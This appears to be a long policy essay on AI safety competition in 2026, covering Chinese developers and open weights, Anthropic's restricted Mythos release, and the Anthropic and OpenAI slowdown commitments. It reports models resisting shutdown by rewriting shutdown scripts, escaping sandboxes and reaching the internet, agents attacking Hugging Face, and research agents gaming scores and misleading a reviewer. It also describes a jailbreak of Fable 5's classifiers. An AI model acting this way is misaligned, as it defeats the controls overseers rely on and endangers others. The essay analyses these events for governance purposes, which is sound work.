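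Comparing models with their rivals also makes more sense for misuse than for scheming. Suppose Moonshot publishes a model that is better at hacking than DeepSeek's next one. Criminals would gain little from DeepSeek's model, so it is reasonable to treat its release as less dangerous. But if DeepSeek's model had hidden aims, Moonshot's stronger model would not make those aims harmless. The comparison could even place a scheming model at L1, where the rules are loosest.

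Other Chinese companies have also begun to restrict their releases. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. MiniMax said that M4 could escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure, and it strengthened its security in response. Concordia AI's headlines from the autumn mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and curbs on hacking by Moonshot's Kimi.

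The trailing developers now show some restraint, though they have mostly announced limits on releasing models, meant to prevent misuse. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have a track record.

### Chinese rules and official warnings

Chinese developers do face binding rules, but these mostly concern other dangers. China's internet regulator issued rules for generative AI several years ago. Since then, it has not hurried to add binding law and has worked through a standards body that updates a safety framework each year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law calls for better monitoring of AI risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says it creates no new duties for developers. A newer binding rule for companies that offer AI companions bans them from offering virtual partners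 or family members to minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The courts may matter more in the long run. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court holds providers of generative AI software liable only if they are at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. If judges came to treat a published safety method as ordinary care, a developer that ignored it would risk losing in court. Followers would then have a reason to adopt the leader's methods, although lawsuits come only after the harm.

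Official Chinese statements about loss of control over AI have become much stronger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was drawing attention to the risk. On 3 November, the national planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems' whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

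That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

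An essay in a party journal does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, though it can help lead to a law. So far, the government has been permissive in its decisions about actual models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says Beijing may introduce tiers of control.

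Such controls might have little to do with scheming. One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says it is unclear whether the talk of restrictions reflects worry about misaligned AI or fear that foreigners will acquire Chinese know-how. A rule that kept the best Chinese weights inside China would help protect that know-how, but it would not stop a developer from training a model that schemes.

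### What open weights change

A company that runs its own model can add filters and monitors, but these are not included when it publishes the weights. In a Concordia AI test described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's guardrails and 40% without them. To account for this, DeepSeek's policy requires tests without those guardrails before any release of weights.

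Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals remain when the weights are released, but anyone with the weights can train them away. Lawfare cited research from May 2026 that had made this quick and easy. Some models need little tampering to comply with harmful requests. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in tests by the US government's CAISI, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

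Scheming differs from misuse here because criminals have a clear motive to remove a model's refusals, but almost nobody wants an AI that secretly works against them. If a developer managed to publish a trustworthy model, most copies would probably stay trustworthy. The exceptions would be copies whose users accidentally damaged their honesty by retraining them carelessly or training them hard for some other goal.

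The problem is worse if the published model is already a schemer. Its developer cannot shut down every copy at once, as it could with a closed model, and can only warn people to stop using theirs. Others would have to contain the model without the developer's help or a list of the copies.

The case for openness is that outsiders can look for such problems. They can run any test, examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to see what changes, without asking the developer or accepting its terms on what they publish. DeepSeek argues that openness also strengthens society's defences. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* favours keeping access to open models and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

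Scrutiny by outside researchers, who can learn from weak models at little risk, is a strong reason to publish the weights of models that are too weak to do much harm by scheming. It is a weaker reason to publish a frontier model's weights, because the scrutiny comes after release, when a discovery can no longer protect people already running the model. A developer could get part of the benefit by giving outside researchers the weights some months before the public.

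### Ten failures in small open models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives encouraging technical evidence that the leader's safety research can reduce ordinary faults in its followers' models. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. They tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, power seeking, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The faulty models were open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta, Google, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

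Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the others' results, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

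A model that went from 40% to 85% on a test would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across the tests, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. This discouraged agents from doing well on one test at the expense of another. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

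The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate week-long run, agents reduced all ten faults together in a 32-billion-parameter model from Z.ai and a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. So the approach works on models from two trailing developers, although both models are well behind the frontier.

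Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not improve it after seeing results.

The study's limits matter more for scheming. It defined deception as stating, under pressure, something the model knew to be false, which does not require a hidden long-term aim. A capable schemer might pass all these tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that agents cannot work on a failure that is too new or rare to have a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that automated research on questions people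 find hard to judge could produce convincing results with serious errors that nobody notices. A company might then believe it had solved the problem.

The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitors caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, most of them agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but a trailing developer that copied the system without its monitors would have less reason to trust the results.

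### Which methods spread

Followers should be able to afford this approach. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 for each fault, plus the cost of the chips. Chen and colleagues published their code, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already released a similar tool in March, described in *A3*. Most of the successful methods trained the small model on its own answers, so a follower would not need a stronger model to imitate. It would still need a capable model to act as the researcher, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Nobody has shown how well Kimi or DeepSeek's models would do that job.

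Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice spreading. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number before 2025. DeepSeek joined them a year later. Its policy refers to dangers defined in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which suggests that followers may adopt a practice more easily once local organisations have adapted it. MiniMax decided to reserve some abilities for selected institutions, much as leading American companies had done with hacking skills, though it may have reached that decision independently.

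These practices are fairly easy for developers to adopt. A framework takes staff time but doesn't affect training, and withholding a hacking tool protects the developer's own computers and those of its neighbours. Signing a pledge is easier still. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signatories from other countries also complied unevenly.

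It is much harder to find a follower that has adopted a leader's method against scheming when doing so put it at a real disadvantage. Such a method might require a developer to keep its model's reasoning readable, let outside investigators in, or delay a training run. Chinese researchers produced 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But most of the research groups are at universities, so developers still have to choose to use their findings.

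A leader that wants its methods to spread would therefore do best to make them cheap, publish the code and show that the methods do not weaken the model. Its own conduct also matters. A Future of Life Institute reviewer thought that Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by making its promise to pause depend on what competitors did. A follower that copies the leaders' current frameworks may copy that condition too, and then each company could wait for another to pause first.

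## Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, without waiting for any rival to do the same. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally strong tool. The record of the next seven months shows roughly how long this head start lasted and how much defenders repaired in that time.

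### April to October

The restriction began on 7 April with Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme of the same name. Eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview for cyber defence, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including one that was 27 years old and some in every major operating system and web browser.

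On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many other developers to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model of the same class. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. Small AI systems called classifiers check each conversation with Fable 5 and pass anything that looks like hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class and still could not use its full hacking ability.

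Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

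Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. The order had not covered Mythos Preview, but it took the newer Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, and from partners outside the United States for longer. It also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

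In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger programme with three levels of access, to which security professionals can apply.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) assesses the two skills separately.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the usual pace, a model this good would have appeared around November. Anthropic's lead over its competitors was smaller than seven months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also two to three months ahead of the trend. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on tests of an early version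 of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received. Several of the tests were also too easy to reveal a difference between the models.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview at first found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

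### When rivals caught up

OpenAI was the first to catch up. Axios reported in late June, about eleven weeks after the Glasswing announcement, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on unnamed "key benchmarks". The ability was still not available to everyone, because OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their best hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

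Open-weight models were a bigger concern because their users do not have to register. The first candidate was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. AISI, whose tests had put it at least four months behind, warned that this result did not show whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump as Mythos Preview. The findings are compatible if, as Epoch AI suspects, weaker models were already good at finding flaws and Mythos Preview stood out mainly at exploiting them.

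Its successor, GLM-5.3, came closer. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time for safety tests with selected security partners. The weights appeared on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. This was eleven days after Z.ai announced the delay, three days earlier than planned, and 140 days after the Glasswing announcement.

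Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The company more than doubled the model's scores on exploitation benchmarks by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2. A follower can therefore close part of a gap like this in about two months without the expense of training a new base model.

Z.ai also claimed the best result on CyberGym, a test in which a model receives a description of a known software flaw and has to use it to make the software crash. This is weak evidence that Z.ai had matched Mythos Preview because, according to Epoch AI, the best models already score close to the maximum. On Epoch's broader index, GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model in mid-October but scored below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than six months earlier.

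| Rival | Date | Time since 7 April | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Late June | 11 weeks | Ahead of Mythos 5 on some benchmarks |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 25 August | 20 weeks | Close, but lower on Epoch's index |
| Any open-weight model | Mid-October | Over 6 months | None had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's index |

### What defenders repaired in time

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard gives the best count of patches. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the 22 May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

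| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, leaving 4,458 reports with no known patch. No dashboard total is available for late August, when GLM-5.3 came out. Two weeks after that release, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger seems to miss many fixes, since it showed only 217 in November, when the dashboard showed 629. Maintainers had therefore probably patched between 202 and 629 flaws when GLM-5.3 came out, and most of the reported flaws were still open.

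Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, calls the programme a "staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives a repair rate of about 0.6%. This comparison is too harsh, because the larger figure includes every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), and maintainers could not have repaired flaws that had not been reported to them.

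Garrity also treats a jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. The figure is therefore some evidence about the quality of its lists, but almost none about whether attackers could have found the flaws.

Stronger criticisms concern the quality of the reports. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that share includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this outside check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the effect on curl, whose maintainers had examined or begun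 to examine 34 reports by early November. They had rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, and the other nine were still pending. One project is too little evidence to judge the accuracy of the other reports, and curl's code is unusually well checked. But each false report takes time a volunteer could have spent on a repair.

Glasswing may have done the most good through repairs at the partner companies, but these are harder to count. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but does not give the total number fixed. Tech Brew reports that partners had originally asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened. Mozilla, for one, reported that it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

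### How much the head start was worth

Mozilla could repair its own code as soon as it found a problem, but an open-source maintainer might receive a report from a stranger, with little time to check it and nobody else to write the patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, even though Anthropic limited how many it reported.

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, three more months without a rival model would have produced only about 300 more patches, and the backlog would have kept growing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the value of a lead depends on both its length and how quickly safety advances, and safety advanced slowly for open-source software.

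A model better at finding flaws could do little about this shortage of labour. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on public sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to businesses fixing their own code. A leader planning a similar restriction might therefore achieve more by paying people to check and write patches than by finding another thousand flaws. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, but set aside $100 million for use of the model. In October it also introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request their own reports, although they must check them themselves.

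A patch also protects people only after they install it. Once models like GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into attacks, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, a burst of fixes can briefly help attackers. Users are therefore better off installing the fixes during the head start than after it.

The restriction also held back defenders. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools, but only about 200 firms had Mythos at the time. A wider release would have helped more defenders, but also more attackers.

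Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But attackers did not have Mythos Preview, and maintainers learned about many of the flaws before the public did, so the figure cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

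### Other possible motives

A company can have several reasons to withhold a model, including the publicity it gets from announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the claims sounded "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not check them. AISI did test the model independently, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found it a step up from earlier models. Together with Epoch AI's review, this makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, though publicity may still have been one of its reasons for withholding the model.

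Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. It planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, which suggests the model was expensive to run. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and after a week they had to pay extra. These limits came three months after the original restriction, and could reflect either a shortage of chips or a pricing decision. But Anthropic also had good reason to want more customers, because it was racing OpenAI to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

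### What the case cannot show about scheming

Anthropic restricted who could use its models but kept improving them. Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, came out nine weeks after the April announcement, and Mythos 5.1 was available by October. Anthropic gave defenders early access without giving up any of its lead. The case therefore cannot show how quickly rivals would catch up if the leader paused training, or how much safer a pause would make the leader's next model.

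Choosing trustworthy users also does not make a model trustworthy, as AISI's own incident with Mythos 5 in July showed.

Some of the benefit would carry over to the threat of a rogue AI, because neither criminals nor an AI acting for itself can exploit a repaired flaw. Glasswing therefore probably made the world slightly better at containing a rogue AI that tries to break into other computers. But the method depended on trusting the model. Partners used Mythos Preview to search their most important systems, and many let it write the patches. A leading developer that withheld a model because it might be scheming could not safely give that model to the companies that run banks and power grids to repair their software. The developer would have to use a weaker model that it trusted more, or use up much of its lead checking the stronger model's work.

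## The 2026 commitments to slow down and how rivals answered

Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview but kept its full lead. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further by interrupting or postponing the training of new models, even though both companies' safety policies list a competitor's carelessness as a possible reason for doing less.

### What company policies say about rivals

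OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards those abilities require. The April 2025 revision included a clause on competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the rival's. In 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

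The clause makes more sense for misuse than for scheming, as does DeepSeek's practice of comparing its models with its rivals'. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could also lower the others' safety standards to just above its own.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a promise to pause development that had become too dangerous. Anthropic dropped the promise, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would no longer be able to do safety research (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version of the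 policy that took effect in July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

This is a good argument against a pause long enough for a careless rival to take the lead, but not against a shorter one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, prefers honesty about such constraints to promises that a company would break. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and a company that wants to go faster can nearly always name a rival as its reason.

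### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), using a phrase from an earlier open letter by employees of the leading AI companies. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no worse in its aims but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

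Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because he did not know what researchers would have done with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 can scheme a little, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can learn from them directly. Greenblatt and Larsen give much the same reason for delaying a pause until models are strong enough to be worth studying.

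Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
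3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This step does not slow development, but it makes later promises easier to believe by reducing the secrecy that can undo a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The time would have to come from the other two steps. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to improve alignment. No company has a lead that long. By Raschka's count, even the three American leaders together are only about three months ahead of the best open-weight model.

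The second step also raises a legal problem, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei asked the US government for a waiver.

### How OpenAI and the White House responded

OpenAI had started to slow down before Amodei's essay appeared. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the pause applied to reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

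In early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about arranging a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was then short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause may therefore have appealed to OpenAI for reasons beyond safety, since chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers.

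Altman backed Amodei's essay on 12 September and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Two days later he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun writing a safety case before any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. Altman pointed out that older policies, including OpenAI's own, had dealt mainly with releasing finished models and neglected their development. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it was worth making to maintain confidence in American developers.

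Amodei's caution about antitrust law had some basis. By late September, TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a slowdown had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

OpenAI stopped again that month after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. This time the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It planned to resume after confirming its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It also decided to stop training the model involved and start a new run with better alignment measures. In October it cut off internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

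The American government took up the part of Amodei's plan that slows companies least. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry but sets no limit on speed, so a company could follow it fully and still train its next model as fast as before.

### What Anthropic postponed

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every leading company. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI, and the government could block models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities.

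Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, which builds the next, without people understanding or intervening. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI greatly speeding up its research.

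Anthropic announced several measures of its own, which Constantin (2026) lists in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*:

- It put off the start of pretraining for its next models, which had been due in November, until January at the earliest. It will wait longer if it has not made enough progress by then.
- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.
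- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, which delayed some launches.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

In the first of these, Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, so the model does not yet exist. Some accounts wrongly describe this as a delayed release, including Landymore (2026), who writes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is holding off releasing its next model. The restriction on Mythos Preview, by contrast, limited the release of a model that had already been trained. Anthropic wants the time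 mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei stressed that no security incident had caused the delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses.

The 14-day wait is an experiment that Anthropic may extend. Amodei concedes that it is much shorter than the period he wants in law. But he argues that it prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one, and gives people time to study the new model first. The blogger Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, agrees that even two weeks would help stop a runaway loop.

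Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. After the September essay, he had compared AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and that the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

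### How much time the measures gain

Even 84 days may overstate the delay, because research continues during each wait. Under a 60-day rule, a company that trained a better model every month would always do its research with a two-month-old model. That model would be a somewhat worse assistant, so progress would slow but not stop.

Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate median delays for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the later automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

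| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, and Lifland warns that his are very uncertain. He also assumes, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company could wait less often by arguing that an improved model was not "significantly" more capable.

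Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic's next product may arrive six weeks later than planned, and the company could lose customers and first place as a result. But its researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime, which a run starting in January can use.

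Forecasts of when capabilities arrive measure days of delay, but Anthropic could also gain in other ways. If the company uses the six weeks to secure the weights and improve its training methods, its model could be safer even if it arrives almost on schedule. Moving more than 100 people to safety work might matter more than the postponement.

Still, the measures fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock make this point about the 60-day rule, and it applies even more to 14 days. Lifland would prefer longer waits and limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown based on safety cases, but it now argues that this is the wrong method for now.

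### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Six days before Amodei's sequel, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

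OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The latter point is correct for scheming, since a withheld model can still sabotage the research it helps with.

If the leaders' private models are much stronger than their public ones, the leaders could also pause for longer than public scores suggest without losing their lead. But a pause would be more urgent, because the dangerous models would already exist inside the companies.

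### The objection about China

A long-standing objection to slowing down is that China would use the time to catch up. Amodei takes this seriously and rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He would keep export controls in place while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

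The blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply to the objection about China. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including three chip bills he supports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with this part of Amodei's essay.

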